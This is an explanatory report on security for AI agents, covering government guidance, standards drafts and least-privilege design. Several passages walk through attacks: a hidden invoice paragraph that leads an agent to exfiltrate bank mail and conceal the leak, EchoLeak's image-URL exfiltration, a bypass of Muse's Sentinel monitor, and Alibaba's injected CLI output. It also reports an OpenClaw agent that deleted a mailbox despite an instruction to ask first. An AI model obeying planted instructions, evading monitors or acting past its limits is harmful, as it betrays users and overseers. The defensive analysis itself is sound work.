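# Security requirements for AI agents that act on phones, computers and the web

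## How agents act and how injected instructions redirect them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools on a user's behalf. The user asks for a result, such as a train booking or a paid bill, and the agent opens pages, reads messages, fills in forms and sends replies until it succeeds or gives up. An agent's errors are more harmful than a chatbot's bad text because the agent works inside the user's own accounts, where it can mistakenly send mail, spend money and delete files.

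Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and anyone can write a web page or email containing instructions meant to steer the model. If the model follows them, the stranger is directing the agent. Security engineers call this attack prompt injection, and most of the security requirements for agents exist because of it.

Agents of this kind became mass products in 2026. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). OpenAI's Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

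### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that does this in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same loop is at the core of agents generally. Suppose a user types "find the plumber's invoice in my mailbox and pay it." The agent has tools for searching, reading and sending mail, and for making payments.

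1. The harness assembles the model's input, the prompt. It is a list of items: the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the arguments it takes, and the user's request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight it should have.
2. The server that runs the model converts the list into a single sequence of tokens, which are integers standing for words or pieces of words. The model extends that sequence one token at a time.
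3. The new tokens amount either to a final answer or to a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the first call is a mail search for the plumber's name.
4. The harness runs the call. The model never touches the mailbox itself; the harness does, with the user's login.
5. The harness appends the call and its result to the prompt and queries the model again, which leads back to step 2.

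The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. Bolin mentions that a single request can lead to hundreds of calls. Codex builds each new prompt by appending to the old one, so tool results normally stay in the prompt until the cycle ends. An email the agent read at its third call can therefore still influence its thirtieth.

The loop also lets developers check each action before it happens. A model's request to send an email, for example, is only text until the harness acts on it. The harness is ordinary code, so a developer can add a check there.

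### A planted instruction in the invoice

Suppose an attacker has taken over the plumber's email account or convincingly impersonates the plumber. The attacker sends an email containing a plausible invoice. Below the invoice, the attacker has added a paragraph for AI assistants in white text on a white background. It is worded as a payment formality that requires the assistant to collect certain messages from the mailbox and send them to a given address for verification before paying.

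The model requests the search, then requests the text of the invoice mail. The harness appends the whole mail to the prompt, including the hidden paragraph, because software reads white lettering like any other text. The prompt now contains the user's request, the amount due, the account number and the attacker's paragraph in one sequence. Models often ignore such a paragraph. If this model treats it as part of the task, its next tool call might be a search for mail from the user's bank. The harness runs the search because the user allowed the agent to search mail, and the bank's messages join the prompt. The model then requests a mail to the attacker's address containing those messages, and the harness sends it. Sending private data to an attacker in this way is called exfiltration. The agent then pays the plumber and reports success without mentioning the leak.

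Each call in this chain was well formed and within the agent's permissions. The attacker did not steal the user's password and needed only an address to write to. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses nearly the same attack as its example in the brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The brief attributes the attack to the combination of three capabilities in one agent: reading untrusted content, accessing private data and communicating externally.

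A forged invoice that replaced the plumber's bank details with the attacker's would be a different attack from prompt injection. The attacker falsifies a fact and doesn't need the agent to mistake anything in the mail for an instruction, so the forgery would also work on a busy human bookkeeper. An agent that pays bills needs protection against both attacks, because even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not stop it from paying the forged account.

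### Direct injection, indirect injection and honest mistakes

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of the attack. In them, GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was supposed to translate a text into French but instead obeyed a counter-instruction inside that text. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) also describes how Twitter users later that week got a recruitment startup's automated account to reveal its instructions and post threats.

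In Goodside's examples, the person typing the input is the attacker. This is direct prompt injection, and its usual victim is the developer, whose rules the attacker overrides. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants text where the system will later read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Here the victim is the system's user, who may notice nothing odd. The invoice attack is also indirect. Coding agents can encounter injected instructions in many places, including code comments, project documentation, images and tool descriptions, according to *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026).

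Injected instructions can also come from a legitimate company. In early December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, confirmed that its official command-line tool had been returning instructions for AI agents in place of ordinary answers. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a developer received a 7,153-byte block of English text requesting, among other things, the computer's login name, its public IP address, the agent's task and the instructions it was operating under. The company described this as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop. There is no evidence that any agent complied. The developer had checked the connection and found a valid certificate for the provider's own domain. The certificate identifies the sender but doesn't establish that an agent should obey the text, so even results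 from a reputable tool count as untrusted content.

Agents also do damage when there is no attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described how an agent built on the OpenClaw software deleted messages from her mailbox, although she had told it to ask first. Goldman (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempted deletion that continued despite repeated commands to stop. The same workflow had behaved well in a test inbox for weeks. According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction during context compaction. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so when the prompt grows too long the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which in this case apparently left out the request to ask first.

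An agent's mistake and an injected instruction can both delete a user's mail, but the difference matters when judging risk. A mistake that occurs once in a thousand runs stays at roughly that rate, while an attacker who finds a wording that works once in a thousand tries can keep sending it, improve it, and use it on other people's agents. Limiting what the agent can do helps in both cases.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

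SQL injection is a similar, older problem. Some websites build commands in SQL, the language databases use, by pasting a visitor's text into a partly written command. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by a new command can end the intended command early and make the database run the new one. In Willison's example, the new command deletes the table of users.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the database a command with a placeholder for the user name and passes the name separately. The database only compares the name with stored names and never executes it as part of the command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a model interface built the same way, with one field for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model of the time already had two such fields, but injections in the data field still worked. By April 2023 Willison judged the idea "extremely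 difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

David C explains why. A database handles commands and data differently, so the placeholder has a real boundary to enforce. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. The harness can label a mail as tool output, as Codex does, but the label becomes tokens in the same sequence as the mail. Whether a sentence under that label changes the model's next action depends on what the model learned in training. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give such text less weight or by marking the text more conspicuously, but neither measure provides the guarantee of a parameterised query.

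The agent has to let the invoice influence what it does, or it could not pay the right sum to the right account. Some of that influence legitimately takes the form of instructions. A plumber may write "please quote the invoice number with your payment", and a good assistant would comply. The defender therefore has to require that mail affect only certain parts of certain actions, which is much harder to express as training than requiring that it have no effect at all.

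David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. This argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof, and it implies nothing about how often attacks succeed against a given model. It also applies only to the model itself, so developers can still separate instructions from data in the harness around it.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

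In the invoice attack, the mail provider saw only the user's agent, properly logged in, reading and sending mail. An older computer security term for such an agent is "confused deputy", a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written with agencies from four allied countries, describes a company whose procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

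Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy by making the program check whose behalf it is acting on. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it cannot make that check reliably. The user's instructions and the attacker's reach it in the same sequence of tokens. The practical advice is to assume that the attacker controls the agent's tools and ask what could happen. With the invoice agent's tools, the attacker could read the whole mailbox, write to anyone as the user, and pay out whatever the account allows.

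An injected instruction can do less if the agent has less access. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs. An agent's permission scope covers the data, actions and destinations it has been granted, and for how long. Each of these can be too broad. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. An invoice agent with a tight scope could read mail from the plumber and make one payment, below a set limit, to a payee the user already has on file, but it could not send mail. The model might still try to follow the planted paragraph, but it would not have the access to carry it out.

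David C reports a stricter version, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's text. Applied literally to the invoice, this rule blocks both the attack and the errand, since the plumber has no right to search the user's mailbox or move the user's money. One part of the system has to extract the amount and account number from the plumber's email and pass them to another part that is allowed to pay. Much of secure agent design involves limiting what can pass between those parts.

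These measures make agents less convenient to use. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people want agents largely for recurring chores, and that permissions expiring after every task are poorly suited to them.

### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

A deterministic control is a check in ordinary code whose result does not depend on a model's judgement. For example, a rule in the harness can restrict outgoing mail to people in the user's address book. A probabilistic control depends on a trained model, so it sometimes fails. Examples are a filter trained to recognise injected instructions and the agent's own training to disregard them.

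The difference matters because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter catches 99 injections in 100 and, generously, that its misses are independent. An attacker who sends 100 differently worded emails gets at least one past it with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The address-book rule gives the same result on the hundredth attempt as on the first. Yue's request to be asked first was a probabilistic control because it existed only as text in the prompt. If the harness had refused to delete anything without confirmation, compaction could not have removed the rule.

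Deterministic controls cover only the cases their author thought of. If an attacker writes from the plumber's real account and the plumber is in the address book, the rule lets the agent send the stolen mail to that account. These controls also interfere with legitimate work, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends adding filters and other probabilistic controls, while David C would rely mainly on the deterministic ones.

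Software bugs can also defeat an agent's defenses. Meta's team designed Muse on the assumption that the agent might be under attack, so everything it sent out had to pass through a monitoring layer called Sentinel. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) describes how the security firm NebuSec got around Sentinel in a laboratory demonstration. A page that the agent opened could copy the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server without an approval prompt. The researchers then combined a flaw in Muse's built-in browser with one in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to take over the user's cloud machine, including Sentinel. They did not get into other users' machines. NebuSec says that Muse's team has fixed the flaws, but Meta has not publicly confirmed this. These are familiar kinds of software flaws, which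 engineers can find and patch one at a time.

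## What governments and standards bodies ask for

Since 2025, several governments and standards bodies have been setting out how much access an agent should have and what has to happen before it acts. These are design questions that a patch cannot settle. Most of the documents are voluntary advice or unfinished drafts, which do not bind developers the way a law such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does.

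### The six-agency guidance

The most detailed guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, announced its release on 1 May. It is meant for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies, and has separate parts for developers, vendors and operators of agents. This includes companies that build agents for home use, but not the people who use them at home.

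The agencies sort the risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its work needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity. The compromised procurement agent is their example.
- Design and configuration risks come from a careless set-up, such as giving a third-party component broad access without reviewing what it needs.
- Behaviour risks arise when the agent does something its operators did not intend. In one example, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.
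- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. One agent invents a result, for instance, and the next accepts it as fact.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why something happened. If several agents each handle part of a payment and the logs are scattered, the operator may be unable to find the one that made the mistake.

The agencies discuss prompt injection in three places rather than in a group of its own: among the weaknesses that agents inherit from language models, under behaviour, and where they describe tools that can send instructions back to the model. A developer mainly worried about injection has to collect the advice from all three.

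The agencies' most concrete advice is about permissions. Some systems check an agent's permissions only when it starts and reuse the result for later requests. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that works this way. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can use the stored permissions to reach account functions that should need a new check for every request. The agencies recommend that a central policy service approve or deny each request as it arrives. Credentials should expire when the job ends and cover only the resources, operations and period the job needs. An agent should be unable to change its own privileges. If it delegates work to another agent, the delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

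For the invoice agent, this means the policy service would check each payment and its payee when the agent requests it, instead of relying on a box the user ticked at installation. The same check protects the mailbox less, because a policy that simply lets the agent search mail would also allow the search for the bank's mail that the planted paragraph prompts. To block that search, the policy must distinguish the bank's mail from the plumber's.

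The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping an allow list of tools and versions and verifying it regularly. One reason is that attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones. Another is that models are more likely to pick tools with persuasive descriptions, so the agencies want descriptions in a standard format without sales language. They also suggest dividing an agent system into roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In the invoice case, a Reader could open the mail and an Actuator could pay. The agencies ask for clear boundaries between the roles but do not specify what a Reader may pass to an Actuator.

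A human should approve any high-impact action before the agent takes it. The system's designers or operators decide which actions qualify, because an agent that could decide for itself could also be persuaded not to ask. The agencies' examples are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. For actions with moderate stakes, they propose that several agents approve, and that a human also approve when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents offers weaker protection if they all read the same mail, because a paragraph that misleads one may mislead the others.

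The recommendations on injected content are much vaguer. The agencies advise developers to arrange the prompt in a clear hierarchy of instructions, validate and sanitise all inputs, add filters for prompt injection and check tool responses for unsafe instructions. They acknowledge that input controls are only a partial remedy. Sanitising an input to a database has a definite meaning, such as stripping out command characters, but an invoice has none to strip out, and the guidance gives no rule for telling the plumber's legitimate requests from the attacker's.

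This may be why the agencies' general advice is so cautious. They say organisations should first consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of automating it, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this advice literally would not give an agent the invoice task, because a mailbox is full of sensitive data and a bank transfer is hard to reverse. Consumer products such as OpenAI's Dots have taken the opposite approach.

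The advice to use agents only for low-risk work is also hard to reconcile with the document's approval rules for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if organisations followed it. The agencies probably mean the limit to be temporary, since they recommend starting with small, well-defined tasks, extending access in phases, and remaining cautious until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They do not say how an organisation would know when that has happened.

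### The US standards programme

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is largely responsible for developing those standards. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so newer NIST documents call AI agents "SI agents". NIST's AI centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Part of its role is to help industry develop voluntary standards.

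CAISI began with NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January, which invited developers, deployers and security researchers to describe the threats they saw and the defences they used. The request covers only agents that make lasting changes outside themselves, not ordinary chatbots. It concentrates on three dangers that come from using a machine-learning model: attacks through hostile data, including indirect prompt injection; models with a deliberately planted backdoor; and untampered models that pursue the wrong objective. CAISI's own tests had already shown that attackers could hijack agents, and it now asked how well controls work at the level of the model, the surrounding system and human oversight, and whether anyone had practical ways to undo an agent's unwanted actions.

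*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. Commenters thought that established security principles still apply but need adapting, and they asked the government for guidance on implementation. Many of the concrete proposals concerned identity. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among those who want each agent to have its own verifiable credentials, with limited authority that a service can revoke at machine speed. Okta has a commercial interest in this because it sells identity software, but the six agencies independently recommend much the same thing.

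NIST has two projects that could turn such proposals into instructions, the first of which concerns identity. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, proposed applying existing identity standards to agents. The centre, which builds demonstration systems from commercial products, also asked for views on controls against prompt injection. If the invoice agent had its own identity, the mail provider could give it narrower access than the user has and record its actions separately. Identity alone would not stop the attack, because the genuine agent sends the stolen messages using valid credentials.

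The NCCoE project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards*. Comments closed on 2 April, but the page for NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes a "potential" project. NIST staff have also been writing about the subject on the agency's blog. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series, appeared there on 27 October.

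The second project would produce control overlays. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls for information systems, Special Publication 800-53. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a selection from that catalogue, adjusted and supplemented for a particular use. A company with a single agent that handles mail and payments could follow a ready-made set of controls instead of working out which parts of the catalogue apply to it. NIST proposed five overlays in August 2025, including one for single agents and another for systems of several agents. It hoped to issue the first public draft early in the US fiscal year that began that October. When it last updated *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, on 20 October 2026, only the overlay for predictive AI, which covers models that classify or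 forecast, had even an annotated outline. The finished overlays will also be optional, and NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

Both projects run alongside the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which CAISI launched on 17 February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. The announcement contains no security requirements, but NIST promised research, guidelines and other results in the following months.

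The main recent result for agents is a common vocabulary. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a new draft of its *Adversarial Machine Learning* report, which classifies attacks and the defences against them. The draft focuses on agents and includes an index of attacks specific to them. It is open for comment until 18 December, and NIST intends the report to inform later standards and practice guides. The classification helps developers and assessors use the same terms, but it gives developers no requirements to meet.

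### International drafts and industry lists

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, is working on a Recommendation titled *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent* (work item X.S-AIA). According to ITU's entry for the work item, the document would identify threats and then set requirements for four capabilities of an agent: perception and cognition, planning, memory, and action. Its supporters are China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and three Chinese companies: China Mobile, the phone maker vivo and the equipment maker ZTE. ITU Recommendations become binding only where national law adopts them. This one was still under study when the entry was last updated, in August 2025, with completion planned for March 2027.

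Arranging requirements by capability might suit the invoice case. A requirement on perception could govern how the agent reads the mail, and a requirement on action could govern the payment. The published summary is not that detailed, so nobody can build an agent to meet it yet.

Chinese engineers also submitted a draft, *Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Three of the draft's four authors work at Huawei. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it has no official standing unless the IETF takes it further. This version is dated 28 February 2026 and expired on 1 September. It describes companies in which a "master agent" receives requests from outside and distributes the work to other agents.

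Most of the draft concerns identity and access. Before an agent receives credentials, it should prove that it holds its private key. It may also have to provide evidence about the state of the machine it runs on, an inventory of its models and other components, and a link to the person or role it acts for. The master agent checks each request against a policy. When it passes work on, it should reduce the access rights at each step, and the systems that hold the data should make their own decision instead of trusting the master agent's. This would have helped in the agencies' procurement example, where other agents trusted the compromised one without checking.

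Ni and colleagues mention prompt injection only once. They write that because of it, agents "SHOULD NOT" have direct access to secrets such as passwords and keys, and should get temporary tokens through a trusted intermediary. In IETF drafts, "SHOULD NOT" in capitals means that a developer may depart from the rule only for a good reason and after considering the consequences. The rule is specific enough to implement, and it keeps an attacker from tricking the agent into revealing a password, but it doesn't prevent the invoice attack, which needs no password.

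The paper leaves open whether an agent should inherit its owner's access rights, have separate rights of its own, or use a new model of authorisation, and says this needs more discussion. This is the most important question for the confused deputy problem, because if the invoice agent inherits all its user's rights, whoever planted the paragraph can use all of them through the agent.

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common security risks in web applications, is the main reference among industry groups. It now has a list for agents, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, which the six agencies include in their further reading. Developers who use a list of risks still have to find the controls. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) helps by mapping 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 existing frameworks, including NIST's and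 the EU's AI Act. The agencies also point to *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, which covers AI systems in general.

### Comparing the requirements

A requirement can specify a property of the design, such as a list of approved tools, or an outcome, such as the agent never paying a stranger because of text in an email. An assessor can verify a design property by inspecting the system. Outcomes are closer to what the user cares about, but verifying them means finding out how the agent behaves under attack. Only the six-agency guidance and the IETF draft are developed enough to compare in this way.

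| Requirement | Documents that contain it | Design or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent its own verifiable identity | Australian Signals Directorate; Ni and colleagues | Design |
| Limit access to what the task needs | Australian Signals Directorate; Ni and colleagues | Design |
| Check authorisation at each request | Australian Signals Directorate; Ni and colleagues | Design |
| Use short-lived credentials | Australian Signals Directorate; Ni and colleagues | Design |
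| Keep passwords and keys out of the agent's reach | Ni and colleagues | Design |
| Allow only approved, verified tools | Australian Signals Directorate | Design |
| Stop agents from changing their own privileges | Australian Signals Directorate | Design |
| Filter inputs and tool responses for injected instructions | Australian Signals Directorate | Design, with no required detection rate |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Australian Signals Directorate | Design |
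| Keep agents approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones | Australian Signals Directorate | Outcome, with no test |

The two documents agree on identity, narrow access and fresh checks, and the US commenters would recognise most of this list. These are long-standing principles of computer security applied to a new kind of program, so the agreement is weak evidence that they are enough for agents.

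Almost every row lists a design property, perhaps partly because outcomes are so hard to measure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that small changes in wording can change the results of current evaluation methods, and that these methods only partly capture real conditions. They think these gaps could make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. A regulator who required an agent to resist injection would have no settled way to check whether it did.

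Even the design requirements often depend on undefined terms. An agent should have only the minimum access its task requires, which is clear for paying one invoice, but an agent told to "look after my email" needs the whole mailbox. "High-impact" actions need approval, but the agencies leave each organisation to classify its own actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Two companies could therefore treat the same £300 payment differently and both follow the guidance. Third-party components should come from "trusted sources", but Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool returned instructions to agents even though it really did come from Alibaba Cloud.

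A developer can still use these documents by turning their general terms into specific rules. For the invoice agent, "minimum access" could mean that it can read mail only from the plumber's address and only until the bill is paid. "Human approval for high-impact actions" could mean that the payment service rejects any payee the user has not confirmed, even if the model outputs that the user already did. A tester can check each rule by sending the agent a suitable email and seeing what the software does.

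## Listing what the agent can reach and limiting its permissions

Before limiting an agent with a rule such as "read only the plumber's mail", a developer has to know what the agent can access. The agent usually has more access than anyone intended, because permissions come in bundles. A user who connects a mailbox so that the agent can find one invoice may also give it ten years of correspondence, the contact list and the ability to send mail.

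### Making the inventory

The inventory consists of four lists: what the agent reads, what private data it can reach, what it can do, and how information can leave. The developer goes through the tools and logins one by one and writes down everything each of them allows, whatever the agent is meant to use it for. The Frontier Model Forum judges the risk of a tool in much the same way, by the data it can access, the state it can modify and whether it can communicate outside set boundaries. For the invoice agent, the lists might look like this:

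| List | Obvious entries | Entries that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Mail text | Attachments, subject lines in search results, tool descriptions, its own saved notes |
| Private data | Mailbox, bank balance | Password-reset mails, payment history, contacts |
| Actions | Sending mail, paying | Deleting mail, setting up automatic forwarding, adding a payee |
| Ways out | Sending mail | Images and links in the agent's answers, web requests, calendar invitations, the reference text on a payment |

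The agent's own notes count as untrusted because an attacker may have influenced them. Gadgil and colleagues found that an attacker who plants instructions in an agent's memory files can attack later sessions as well as the current one, according to *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, a project page of the University of Washington's Security and Privacy Research Lab. Password-reset emails matter because they can be used to get into the user's other accounts. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) imagines an attacker emailing the agent to ask it to forward the reset emails and then delete them.

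The ways data can leave the system are the hardest to list completely. Willison calls them almost limitless, since any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link can send data out. A web address can contain extra text after the name of the site, and the site's owner can see the whole address in the server's log. If the agent's software requests a picture from the attacker's site and the address contains a sentence from the user's mail, the attacker receives that sentence even if the picture doesn't exist.

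### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

With the inventory done, the developer can look for dangerous combinations. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of three capabilities:

- access to the user's private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images controlled by an attacker can reach the model;
- a means to "externally communicate in a way that could be used to steal your data".

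If an agent has all three, an attacker can get it to fetch private data and send it out, as in the invoice attack. Willison names 17 products and services in which researchers had found this weakness by June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. Users who combine tools from different suppliers have no vendor to do this for them, and sometimes a single tool provides all three. A connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read issues that anyone may post, open private code repositories, and publish proposed changes containing what it had found there.

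Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three, and cannot start a new session with an empty prompt in between, must not run autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check. Meta allows an agent to switch properties during a session. For example, it may browse the web first and then open internal systems, but it must lose the ability to communicate when it opens them, because text from the web is still in the prompt.

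The trifecta covers only the theft of data, as Willison acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). An agent that can read and delete mail but cannot send anything out passes the test, although an attacker could use it to empty the mailbox. Meta's rule covers this case because deleting mail changes state. Willison welcomed the rule for that reason but soon objected, in a comment quoted in a Hacker News discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy input and state changes as "safe", even though this pair can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that answers strangers' questions on a public forum could post a scammer's link there.

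The invoice agent has all three of Meta's properties, so under the rule it may not pay bills unattended. Meta suggests that a mail agent could avoid the problem by processing only mail from trusted senders. That would stop strangers, but not an attacker who has taken over the plumber's account.

Both tests also have only yes-or-no answers. An agent that can read one invoice and an agent that can read the entire mailbox both count as having private data, so a developer can use the tests to spot a dangerous combination but not to judge how much an attacker could take. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it does not cover excessive privileges or the agent's own mistakes.

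### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how easily a developer can overlook a way out. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found the flaw, which is number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the firm's account of it:

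1. The attacker sends an employee a mail whose instructions read like an ordinary business request to a person. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions does not flag it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves material to answer it, including the attacker's mail, and the model follows the instructions. It puts sensitive details from its prompt into the address of an image in its answer and leaves the attacker's mail unmentioned.
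3. Microsoft's software removes links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it does not recognise a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's app loads the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved domains, but one of these hosts a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request. That service passes the image request, with the stolen details in it, to the attacker's server.

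The employee did not have to click on anything, although the attack depended on someone asking Copilot a suitable question. The data left through the app that displayed Copilot's answer. Copilot could not send mail on its own, so a developer who listed only its tools might have concluded that it lacked the trifecta's third part, a way to send data out.

Two of the safeguards that failed, the link filter and the list of approved domains, were deterministic, but the filter did not cover the alternative notation and the list did not account for an approved service that fetches pages for others. An inventory therefore has to include what each approved destination can do with a request.

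Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request to the attacker's site came from ChatGPT's servers, so a firewall around a company's own computers could not block it, and it might not appear in the user's browser or the company's network monitoring.

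Narrower permissions could have stopped EchoLeak either when the outside email entered the prompt or when the stolen data left through a web address. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping email from outside senders separate from internal documents in the prompt, although this leaves some relevant information out of the answers. The Frontier Model Forum describes systems that let agents automatically open only web addresses that are already publicly indexed, which would exclude an address containing newly stolen text.

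### Narrowing the invoice agent's grant

A developer can narrow a grant by data, action, destination, amount and time. In the invoice case, this could mean the following:

| Limit | Wide grant | Minimal grant |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole mailbox and the bank account's history | Messages from the plumber's address in the last 60 days |
| Action | Read, send and delete mail; pay; add payees | Read mail; make one payment |
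| Destination | Any mail address, any bank account | The plumber's account, as already saved by the user |
| Amount | The account balance | £300 |
| Time | Until the user revokes access | Until the bill is paid, or seven days |

With the wide grant, the planted paragraph can make the agent do everything described earlier. Removing the right to send mail blocks the most direct way to leak data, but the agent could still put a stolen sentence in the reference text of a small payment to the attacker. Restricting payments to a fixed payee blocks that route as well. Limiting the data the agent can read also protects against routes the developer has overlooked, because the agent cannot leak the bank's messages if it cannot read them.

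Under the minimal grant, the attacker can still make the agent pay the plumber the wrong amount, up to £300, or not pay at all. These harms are small, and the user can probably correct them by phoning the plumber.

The limits protect the user only if the attacker cannot set them. The user should choose the plumber's address and account on a screen that the model does not control. If the agent copied the account number from the invoice into its own permissions, a forged invoice would give the agent permission to pay the forger.

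Filling in such a form for every errand would be tiresome, so researchers are trying to automate it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that adapt permissions to the individual user. Five predict the right policy from context, such as the user's request, without asking the user to specify anything. One, MiniScope, uses an optimisation program to find the smallest sufficient set of privileges. Michael and Roesner point out that systems in which a model writes the code that enforces the policy remain open to prompt injection. It would be safer to derive the limits from the user's request alone, before the agent opens any mail.

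### Scopes, tokens and separate accounts

The developer can use only the limits that the mail provider and the bank support. Most providers use OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving an app access to an account without giving it the password. The app sends the user to the provider's login page with a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as "read mail". If the user agrees, the provider issues an access token, a string that the app attaches to later requests. The provider checks the token's scopes and expiry time before it answers. Many apps also receive a refresh token, which they can use to get new access tokens without asking the user again.

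The provider decides which scopes exist, and they are often too coarse for an agent. Gmail has separate scopes for reading and sending, so the invoice agent can read mail without permission to send it. But the read-only scope covers the entire mailbox, and no scope covers only the mail from one plumber. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension from 2023, let an app request permission to pay a certain amount to a certain account, but only if the bank supports the extension.

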